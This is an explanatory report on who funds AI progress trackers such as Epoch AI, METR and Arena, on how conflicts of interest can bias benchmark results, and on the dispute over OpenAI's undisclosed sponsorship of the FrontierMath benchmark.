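# Who pays for AI progress trackers: funding, conflicts of interest and independence

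## What AI progress trackers are and who pays for them

An AI progress tracker is an organisation that regularly publishes measurements of what artificial intelligence can do, what goes into building it, or how widely people use it. Epoch AI, METR, the ARC Prize Foundation, Arena, Artificial Analysis and Stanford University's AI Index are among the best known. Journalists, officials and executives rely on trackers to judge how fast AI is advancing, because few people can test a leading model themselves and the companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, profit from good scores. Some trackers take money, free computing or early access from the companies whose models they measure. How much that matters depends on what the trackers produce, how they produce it and who pays for each part of the work.

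### What trackers publish

Most of the figures that trackers publish are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models, and a leaderboard ranks the models by their results. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, runs some benchmarks itself, collects the results of others from outside sources, and puts both in one public database. The database's landing page was Epoch's most visited page in 2025, according to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, combines the results of several tests into one number, its Intelligence Index. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task.

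Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types any request, reads the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Elo system, which comes from competitive chess, according to LMArena's *FAQ*. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. Visitors had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

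METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. Its researchers work out how long a human programmer needs for each task, then estimate the longest tasks each model can handle. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces these estimates from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence for an upper bound. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evidence on skills that could speed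 up AI research and described those skills as getting harder to measure.

Other products cover the industry more than the models. Epoch tracks the construction of large data centres, partly through building permits, to estimate how much computing power they will add. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed a single season's output, which included an estimate of how many AI agents could soon exist (nearly 2 billion at the upper bound), trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, and figures on OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding. Stanford's AI Index has published reports since 2017, covering investment, education and policy as well as technical performance.

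Policymakers, companies and academics all use AI progress trackers. Policymakers in the United States, Britain and the European Union have referred to the AI Index, according to the *AI Index* page of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). On its website, Artificial Analysis lists the US Federal Reserve, Bloomberg and *The Economist* among those who cite it, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, whose models it ranks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two trackers to measure how the cost of a given level of AI performance changes over time. It takes Epoch's records of how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and by which AI companies charge) each model used on a benchmark, and multiplies them by the prices Artificial Analysis published, so an error in either source would affect the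 result.

### How a benchmark score is made

People have to write a benchmark's tasks and establish the right answers, and on hard subjects they have to be specialists. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists $200,000 from the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner in January 2025 for the pilot of a new benchmark. Two months later, Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems that Epoch had developed with OpenAI's money. Designers often test people on the tasks as well, since a model's score means little without a human score for comparison. The ARC Prize Foundation does this for its benchmarks, which consist of puzzles that people can solve but AI models, at least at first, cannot. Its co-founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, paid the whole cost in 2024. The following year, in ARC Prize's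 *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, they asked donors for money, chiefly to develop a third version.

The designers must then decide who may see the questions. If both questions and answers are public, a model may have been trained on them, and a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Trackers therefore keep a holdout set of questions whose answers, and sometimes wording, they withhold from every AI company. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* lets anyone practise on the public tasks but allows only a few trusted parties to see the private ones. The foundation tests leading models on a third set, which is only "semi-private" because testing a company's model requires sending the questions to servers outside the foundation's control.

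Set-up comes next, and its main expense is engineers' time. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the nonprofit Epoch AI, describes the choices involved in running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The tester has to word the instructions and choose a temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. These choices made little difference on such a simple test. One model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across various wordings and temperatures, a spread that chance alone could explain.

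Agentic benchmarks are much more sensitive to the test setup. The model works through many steps, reading files, running commands and correcting its mistakes. It does this inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. The tester also has to build and maintain a virtual computer for the model to work on. OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with that infrastructure.

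The tester sends each task to the model through an API, a connection for which the provider normally charges by the token. Epoch's staff got different scores when they ran the same openly available models through several hosting firms, because some firms cut answers short or returned errors. The newest models were affected most. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, gave Epoch the credits for this experiment. To test a model before its release, a tracker needs pre-deployment access, which only the developer can grant.

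A model may answer the same question differently on each attempt, so one run is only a sample. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and reports the average with a standard error, and each additional run increases the cost of the evaluation.

Grading can be cheap. A short program can find the letter chosen in a multiple-choice answer, and automatic tests can check code. Other benchmarks need a second AI model as judge, which the tester must also pay for. Even simple grading methods can produce misleading scores. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% on GPQA-Diamond in Epoch's runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it did not put its answers in the required form. Test settings can also affect scores. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on the same questions according to Anthropic, but about 55% across Epoch's 16 runs. Epoch believes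 the settings differed. Such gaps are hard to trace because testers often do not publish their settings.

ARC Prize now caps its spending at $10,000 per semi-private evaluation. METR allowed its models the same amount per run in a 2026 study of AI agents doing research, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, though that included computing for the agents' experiments. Many tests cost far less. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks is about $800. Long tasks cost more. In *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over one software benchmark cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models.

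Benchmarking costs have grown mainly because newer models write so much before they answer. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, Artificial Analysis spent $109 in early 2025 to run seven benchmarks on GPT-4o and $2,767 to run them on o1, an early reasoning model that produced eight times as many tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page says that model produced 110 million output tokens on the nine tests in version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index. At Anthropic's list price of $50 per million, the output alone costs about $5,500. The two sets of tests differ, so these figures don't show how fast costs have risen. But Gundlach and colleagues, who compared costs benchmark by benchmark, found that the price of running the most advanced models rose between 3 and 18 times a year, even as the price of any fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10. Epoch AI relies on other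 people's results for some benchmarks because running them itself would be prohibitively expensive.

### Who pays

Trackers cover these costs with several kinds of support. A donor gives general support, while a sponsor pays for a particular piece of work. In-kind support is help other than cash, chiefly free use of models or computing. Two of the six trackers are businesses. Arena grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and formed a company in 2025. Under its old name, LMArena, it launched *AI Evaluations*, a testing service for AI companies, other businesses and software developers. Artificial Analysis gives away much of its data and charges for the rest. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a price of $417 a month for a single user. It also offers private benchmarking to AI companies about to launch a model.

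The table keeps to what each body states about itself. "Not stated" leaves open whether the support exists.

| Tracker and date of its page | Legal form | Main income | Money from AI companies | In-kind support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (entries to October 2026) | Nonprofit | Grants and donations, the largest from Coefficient Giving | Yes: contract work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic | None on its funders page; OpenRouter credits for one study |
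| METR (undated) | Nonprofit | Donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | No; it also refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies | Yes: model access and "significant free tokens" from AI companies |
| ARC Prize (undated, but no earlier than September 2026) | Nonprofit | Donations from individuals, foundations and AI companies | Yes: donations | Yes: accepts API credits and computing, including from AI companies |
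| Arena (undated) | Company, Arena Intelligence Inc. | $250 million in venture funding; sales of evaluations | Yes: AI companies are among the intended customers for evaluations | Not stated |
| Artificial Analysis (undated) | Private company with named individual backers | Subscriptions, reports, advice and custom testing | Offers them private benchmarking and launch support; sums not stated | Not stated |
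| Stanford HAI, for the AI Index (2026 edition) | Programme of a university institute | Philanthropic gifts to the institute | Unclear: HAI credits "supporting partners" but does not describe their support | Not stated |

The trackers in these entries have several kinds of ties to AI companies and funders. An AI company can sponsor a benchmark without the public knowing at the time, and OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath is the main example. The sponsor may also get to see the questions, which is a separate problem from the money. Arena and Artificial Analysis offer services to the companies they rank. METR takes no cash from AI companies but needs their models for much of its work. The nonprofits depend on philanthropic funders, and Epoch AI's largest, Coefficient Giving, is also a large funder of work on the risks of AI. A table of income would not show shareholdings or positions at AI companies.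 Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, and Stanford HAI names Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the people behind the AI Index.

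## What a conflict of interest is and how it can bias a measurement

A tracker that takes an AI company's money has a conflict of interest, even if its scores are accurate. Medicine has defined the term carefully because drug companies pay for so much of the research on their own products. Dennis Thompson's influential 1993 definition, quoted in Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003), describes a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research.

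*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine, keeps Thompson's distinction between primary and secondary interests but refers to a risk of undue influence rather than a tendency. It defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary one. For a tracker, the primary interest is an accurate measurement that readers can rely on. Secondary interests include income, recognition, promotion and favours to friends. Most of these are legitimate, since trackers have to pay their staff, and they do harm only when they carry too much weight in a decision. The report cites research suggesting that even small gifts may affect decisions, sometimes without the recipient noticing.

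### Conflict, bias, misconduct and appearance

On this definition, a conflict of interest is part of the situation, whether or not anyone acts on it. A tracker that sells advice to an AI company and also ranks that company's models has a conflict of interest even if every rank is correct. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists this arrangement among the possible conflicts of organisations that evaluate AI.

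Bias is a consistent error in one direction, and it can arise without a conflict of interest. For example, Epoch AI came across some unreliable hosting firms. A tracker that ran its tests through one of them would underrate the newest models, even though it would gain nothing from the mistake.

Misconduct is a breach of the rules, such as deleting a sponsor's failed runs and presenting the rest as the full set. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a possible case inside an AI company, Meta. It quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that results for the Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

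A tracker can also appear to have a conflict of interest when it has none. If its chart makes OpenAI look good, some readers will suspect that OpenAI paid the tracker, even if OpenAI has given it nothing and the tracker wants nothing from OpenAI. The National Academies advise against policies that contrast "perceived" conflicts with "actual" ones. The contrast implies that a conflict becomes real only once somebody has favoured the secondary interest, and it treats uninformed suspicion as grounds for an accusation.

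People accused of a conflict often ask critics to judge their work instead of their finances. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives, that many people who depend on a decision cannot check it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. This argument applies fairly strongly to AI benchmarks with secret questions, because most readers cannot rerun them.

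Conflicts also differ in severity. The committee's criteria include the value of the secondary interest, how long and close the relationship is, how much discretion the professional has, how far the consequences reach and how strong the outside review is. A single small fee for running a multiple-choice test with a public answer key would rank low, because the method leaves the tracker little to decide. A multi-year contract to design a new benchmark would rank much higher, especially if it paid for a large part of the tracker's budget and nobody independent reviewed the questions.

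### Whether convictions count

Conflict-of-interest policies focus on money. According to the committee, this is because money is easier to measure and regulate than other interests, not because it is more corrupting. People disagree about whether a researcher's beliefs and loyalties should also count as conflicts of interest. The answer matters for trackers whose staff and funders share a view of where AI is heading.

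Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, begin with a 2005 lawsuit against Imperial Tobacco. The Scottish judge considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side, who had spent their careers on the subject. Bero and Grundy think the reverse is true. They propose three rules of thumb for identifying a conflict of interest: a person could in principle get rid of it, it pushes in a consistent direction, and its influence can spread well beyond one individual. Owning shares meets all three. A researcher can sell shares but can't get rid of their training or beliefs, and ambition doesn't push in a consistent direction, since it may lead one scientist to defend a theory and another to attack it. Bero and Grundy accept that personal relationships can create conflicts, but warn that excluding people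 for their opinions can itself distort a decision. They cite an analysis of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees in which every recusal for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry, and nobody had to step aside for supporting a product.

Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding "interests"*, argue instead that status, belief and the wish to get along with colleagues can drive behaviour as strongly as money, and that financial and non-financial interests are often intertwined. They also report the legal scholar Marc Rodwin's view that the law regulates only financial conflicts, and that a wider definition would be confusing and of little practical use.

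The evidence that researchers' convictions alter their results is mixed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed an experiment in which 71 teams ran 1,253 statistical models on the same data to estimate whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects than teams that opposed it, and five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. But Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traced the association to a coding error that had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams. After they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

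Psychotherapy research offers somewhat stronger evidence. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* describes earlier work that found supportive therapy for depression to be as effective as other psychological treatments after accounting for researchers' allegiance to a rival method. The paper treats allegiance as an ordinary tendency to believe in one's own ideas, without any intent to skew results.

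Under Bero and Grundy's rules, one employee's belief that AI is advancing dangerously fast is an interest but not a conflict of interest. The rules don't settle how to treat a tracker that recruits mainly from people who hold that belief. The influence may then have a consistent direction and reach well beyond one person. If the tracker's grants depend on the belief, there is a financial conflict too. A tracker can address the financial conflict by refusing or limiting money, but the sensible response to a shared belief is to bring in people who disagree.

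### Where an interest can act on a measurement

A tracker can mislead its readers even if all its numbers are correct. Bias can first enter through the choice of what to measure. A sponsor may pay for a mathematics benchmark, for example, while a weakness that nobody pays to test may never appear in the results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose outlook and methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. It also describes research that serves as a distraction. Coca-Cola paid for extensive work on the link between obesity and lack of exercise, a real subject that also drew attention away from sugar.

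The choice of tasks can also affect a model's score. A coding benchmark may consist of short puzzles or repairs to large programs, and a model that does very well on one may do poorly on the other.

A tester's choice of test settings, including the scaffold, can also affect the score, as can the choice of grader when a second AI model does the grading. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that detailed instructions made AI judges less lenient by 28.9 percentage points, and that swapping the judge model shifted leniency by up to 56.1 points. The judges were still 96.5% accurate on average, so a tester could defend many of these choices in good faith.

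Researchers also choose the statistical rules for a study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the thresholds that Meta's researchers used in different studies. In one study of benefits to users' well-being, they accepted results with a p-value below 0.1 (the lower the p-value, the harder it is to attribute a result to chance). In studies of possible harms around the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with outside academics, they applied a stricter correction. People who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the result did not count as significant, although it would have met the threshold used in the well-being study.

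A conflict of interest can also bias how results are released. If an AI company has a model tested privately on five benchmarks and allows publication of only the best three, the published scores are accurate but make the model look better than all five would. Delaying a poor score until six weeks after launch has a similar effect, because many fewer readers will see it. Wording can add bias too, since a tracker may describe a two-point lead within the margin of error as either a tie or a new record. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, note a similar risk in academic papers, where researchers can state a convenient finding with more certainty than it deserves.

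An invented example shows how far honest choices can diverge. Two trackers run the same benchmark of 100 coding tasks on two models, Alder and Birch. Ten of the tasks have faulty answer keys, and neither model gets credit for them. Of the other 90, Alder solves 54 within an hour in the required format, another 6 within an hour but in the wrong format, and 9 more in the required format if it has three hours. Birch solves 62 within an hour, all in the required format, and extra time doesn't help it.

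| | First tracker | Second tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks counted | 90, without the faulty ones | All 100, to match older results |
| Time limit | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Right answer in wrong format | Accepts it | Marks it wrong |
| Alder's score | 69 of 90, or 77% | 54 of 100, or 54% |
| Birch's score | 62 of 90, or 69% | 62 of 100, or 62% |

Both trackers treat the two models alike, and each could justify its rules, since the first measures what a model can do at its best and the second measures what a customer in a hurry will get. Yet Alder wins one comparison and loses the other because of the time limit. With three hours, Alder solves at least 63 tasks, one more than Birch, even under the strict format rule. If Alder's developer were paying the first tracker, the staff could bias the result without altering a score. They would only need to look at early results, notice that the model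 was running out of time and conclude, perhaps sincerely, that an hour was unfair.

### What medicine and technology research have found

Researchers can estimate how often sponsorship has such effects in medicine because most clinical trial reports declare who paid. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It pooled earlier papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, it included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials.

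Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness more often than independent ones, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, that ratio would imply about 76 in every 100 sponsored ones. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with their results. Only four papers had usable data on harms, too few to show a difference.

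The reviewers found no sign that sponsored trials were badly run. They found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up and selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks do not explain. Likewise, a careful test procedure would not by itself rule out such a bias in an AI benchmark.

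Such a ratio might still arise because companies choose to fund trials in which their drugs are better or the competitors are weaker. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing psychiatric trials that tested exactly the same drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial.

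Most of that gap came from selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Measured features of the trials, such as dosage, length and patient characteristics, explained little of it. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other rules and norms were changing at the same time. If AI measurement works similarly, unpublished test results are a bigger concern than altered scores.

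The effect may not be as large for AI benchmarks, however. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to an estimate Oostrom cites, so few people can repeat one. Anyone with a few thousand dollars can rerun many public benchmarks on a released model, so others may soon find that a score was inflated. Outsiders cannot make this check when the questions are secret or the model has not been released.

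Studies of technology research have mostly counted ties to industry. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, and found that 27.65% had at least one author from industry. In 2024 the share was more than a third. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers made up a growing share of the total, were increasingly influential, and were more insular in what they cited. Neither study tests whether the funding or affiliations changed the papers' findings.

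*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing an effect, though in a neighbouring field. Of 295 articles in leading journals, 49% had an author with recent ties to a social media company, but only 20% gave any sign of a tie in the text. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. This fits the idea that industry steers attention away from products and towards users, but the authors say they cannot prove it. Companies may have hired or funded people who already preferred those subjects.

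No published study appears to have measured how sponsorship affects AI progress trackers. The closest evidence is about companies' reports on their own models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research showing that developers often use non-standard prompts and that outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores. Part of that gap may come from the prompts rather than any intent to inflate scores, and the evidence doesn't show what happens when a company pays an outsider to do the measuring. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same pairs of models on comparable tests with different funders, including unpublished tests, in a design like Oostrom's. That would be difficult because there are few trackers and the terms on which AI companies support them are often private.

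## Undisclosed sponsorship: OpenAI and FrontierMath

The terms of OpenAI's funding for FrontierMath were also private until January 2025, when a complaint on an internet forum led Epoch AI to publish a summary. By then the benchmark had been out for nearly 11 weeks, and OpenAI had used it to promote a new model, o3. Epoch's staff, some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems and a researcher at OpenAI have described the arrangement in public. They agree on most of the facts but disagree about why so few people knew them.

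### From the pilot to the apology

Epoch AI began FrontierMath without OpenAI. Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of GitHub, paid for a pilot, according to a footnote in Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. An adviser on the pilot later recalled urging the team to write research-level problems, because it had been focusing on problems at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

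Epoch needed more money to build the full benchmark. It approached several potential funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and contributed money and technical expertise. Epoch has not published the amount. A forum commenter estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, based on Epoch's job advertisements, which offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. The estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, so it may be too high.

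More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and to prevent leaks, Epoch told them not to email one another about the problems or work on them in the online tools Overleaf and Colab. This detail comes from meemi, a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about the risks of advanced AI.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presented the benchmark on 8 November 2024 as hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take specialists hours or days. None of the six models tested, including OpenAI's o1-preview, solved more than 2% of them. Epoch named no sponsor in the accompanying paper. Before the announcement, it had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the company's role, but it went ahead without a usable answer.

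Epoch received permission to disclose OpenAI's support in time for the launch of o3. On 20 December it uploaded a fifth version of the paper, with a new sentence thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". meemi later found that this version had appeared about seven hours before OpenAI's livestream. OpenAI had tested o3 itself. It then announced a score of 25.2%, and its marketing included a bar chart comparing this result with the previous best of 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

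In mid-January 2025, meemi complained in a short LessWrong post that Epoch had kept the funding from the public until the day of the o3 announcement and had never actively told the mathematicians. meemi also relayed a second-hand report that OpenAI had the questions and answers. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, describes meemi as an Epoch contractor. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post and confirmed that OpenAI could see much of the benchmark. Epoch published a fuller clarification on 23 January.

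### What the contract allowed

According to Epoch AI's summary, OpenAI owns all 300 problems, "as is typical of commissioned work". It can see all of the problems and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch withholds as a holdout set.

Epoch may test any company's models on the full set and publish the scores without asking OpenAI. It may not show the questions or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, but not to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

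This left Epoch independent in one important respect, because OpenAI could not stop it from publishing a poor score for an OpenAI model or a good one for a rival's. The November 2024 announcement showed o1-preview failing along with everyone else's models. The project was also not OpenAI's idea, since Epoch had already run a pilot and looked for funders. But OpenAI's technical help gave it some role in shaping the benchmark, and Epoch has not described that role in any detail.

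The rule on sharing also meant that Epoch could not decide by itself to give Anthropic or Google the same access that OpenAI had, or to give the problems to an outside group for checking. In June 2025 OpenAI was still the only AI company with access. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that this had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models".

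Epoch's summary lists no written term about training. Besiroglu had said in his reply that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material. Several readers told him to get the agreement in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that even a written promise would be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check that OpenAI was keeping it.

In the same clarification as the apology, Epoch announced that OpenAI had commissioned it to add even harder problems, which became Tier 4 of the benchmark. OpenAI was to have exclusive access to those too.

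### Where the accounts differ

Besiroglu first wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing its funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. But Epoch clarified a few days later that the agreement had never stopped staff from telling contributors that an AI company was paying.

Both statements can be true. The contract may have barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but left it free to mention an unnamed industry sponsor. Besiroglu's reply fits this reading, since he said Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI company was funding the work without saying which one. Anyone who read only his remark about the contract would have concluded that Epoch had no choice about disclosure. That was true of disclosure to the public, but Epoch could have told every contributor that the work had an industry sponsor, and it failed to do so.

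It is also unclear how many contributors knew about OpenAI's funding. Besiroglu described the communication as inconsistent, which suggests carelessness. In June 2025, Sevilla said that Epoch had disclosed the funding only to contributors who explicitly asked, which sounds more like a policy, even if an unwritten one. His wording also implies that people who asked did learn OpenAI's name, whereas Besiroglu had said that Epoch did not give it. Epoch has not said how many people asked. meemi, who started the dispute, was fairly charitable on this point and thought that the staff who recruited mathematicians might not have been the ones who dealt with OpenAI.

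The statements about the holdout set are harder to reconcile. In his reply, Besiroglu described the set as an existing safeguard, "unseen-by-OpenAI", that Epoch could use to verify results independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set and could not vouch for o3's score until it had used the set. Effective Altruism Forum member bruce added Glazer's correction to a running summary of the affair on 19 January. In its clarification, Epoch said it was "finalizing" the 50 problems, which supports Glazer's account.

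"Unseen" was not quite right either, because OpenAI was to receive the wording of those problems and only the solutions would stay with Epoch. Meemi pointed out that Besiroglu had called the holdout set independently funded in December, whereas the clarification treated it as part of OpenAI's commission. Epoch's main reassurance in the first days of the controversy was therefore an inaccurate description of something that was still only a plan, though none of this shows an intention to mislead.

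OpenAI's account comes mostly from one of its researchers, Nat McAleese, who wrote on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 in any way. In the statements that bruce collected, McAleese said that OpenAI had not trained on the problems or on anything derived from or inspired by them. McAleese also said that OpenAI had downloaded the benchmark long after freezing o3's training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version of the model to announce.

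Before this, meemi had repeated a rumour that OpenAI used the problems for validation, meaning to check models during development. After reading McAleese's statement, meemi wrote that if the statement was true, spreading the rumour had been wrong and misleading. The dates partly support McAleese, because meemi estimates that mathematicians began writing the problems only in about September 2024, so OpenAI can't have had them for long before December. But outsiders can't inspect the download records or training data that would settle the matter, and McAleese spoke only of o1 and o3, not later models. Whether access raised any score is a separate question, and answering it requires testing the models on problems OpenAI has not seen.

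### What contributors and critics objected to

Some of the mathematicians felt deceived. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, wrote on X that six people who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access to it. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known. The six are a small share of the contributors and may not be typical. meemi believed that even some of the paper's named authors had not known about OpenAI's funding.

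Another contributor, a mathematician, commented on the essay *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* that anyone could have inferred from the start that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. The contributor thought the project offered a worse trade-off between AI safety and capabilities than their other research, and drafted an email to withdraw but never sent it. They later thought that staying had been the right decision. The comment suggests that the sponsorship wasn't completely secret, but contributors shouldn't have to guess who the customer is.

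People objected for different reasons. Some had thought of FrontierMath as a private test that would warn when AI had become capable at research mathematics. They worried that if OpenAI could run the test whenever it liked, the problems might help it build stronger models sooner. Others cared about honesty and did not object to the sponsor. One commenter under *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* saw nothing wrong with a safety organisation taking an AI company's money as long as it did not claim otherwise. Another objection, which meemi considered relatively minor, was that people often accept lower fees from a nonprofit funded by philanthropists than they would from a company like OpenAI.

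Outside critics focused mostly on the o3 announcement. Gary Marcus, a sceptic of claims about artificial general intelligence, told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation had been "manipulative and disgraceful". Meyer reported that Marcus wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about training when the article appeared on 21 January.

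The economist Paul Romer went further, writing in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* of "the collapse of Frontier Math". That was premature, since Epoch still publishes scores on the benchmark and released a corrected version in June 2026. Romer also wrote that OpenAI received privileged access in return for secret payment, which broadly matches Epoch's own summary of the contract.

One complaint, which would have applied whoever funded the benchmark, was that OpenAI announced a single score for problems of very different difficulty. About a quarter of the problems were at Olympiad level, half were harder, and the last quarter might take an expert weeks. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* objected that the most famous quotations about the benchmark's difficulty referred to the hardest quarter, while o3 might have earned most of its score on the easiest problems. Glazer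 had partly addressed this in December, saying that of the problems Epoch had seen models solve, about 40% were in the easiest tier, 50% in the middle one and 10% in the hardest.

### Who needed to know what, and when

Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding on 20 December 2024, but that fact leaves out most of what went wrong. Contributors and readers needed the information at different times because they were making different decisions. They also needed to know more than OpenAI's name. The table compares what contributors knew while they were writing problems with what Epoch had told the public by three dates.

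| Fact | Contributors, while writing | Public, 8 November 2024 | Public, 20 December 2024 | Public, 23 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company was paying | Some knew | No | Yes, as "support" | Yes |
| The company was OpenAI | Accounts differ | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI owned the problems | No sign that they knew | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI could see most solutions | Hong's six did not know | No | No | Yes |
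| Epoch needed OpenAI's consent to name it | No sign that they knew | No | Only by implication | Yes |
| How much OpenAI paid | No sign that they knew | No | No | No |

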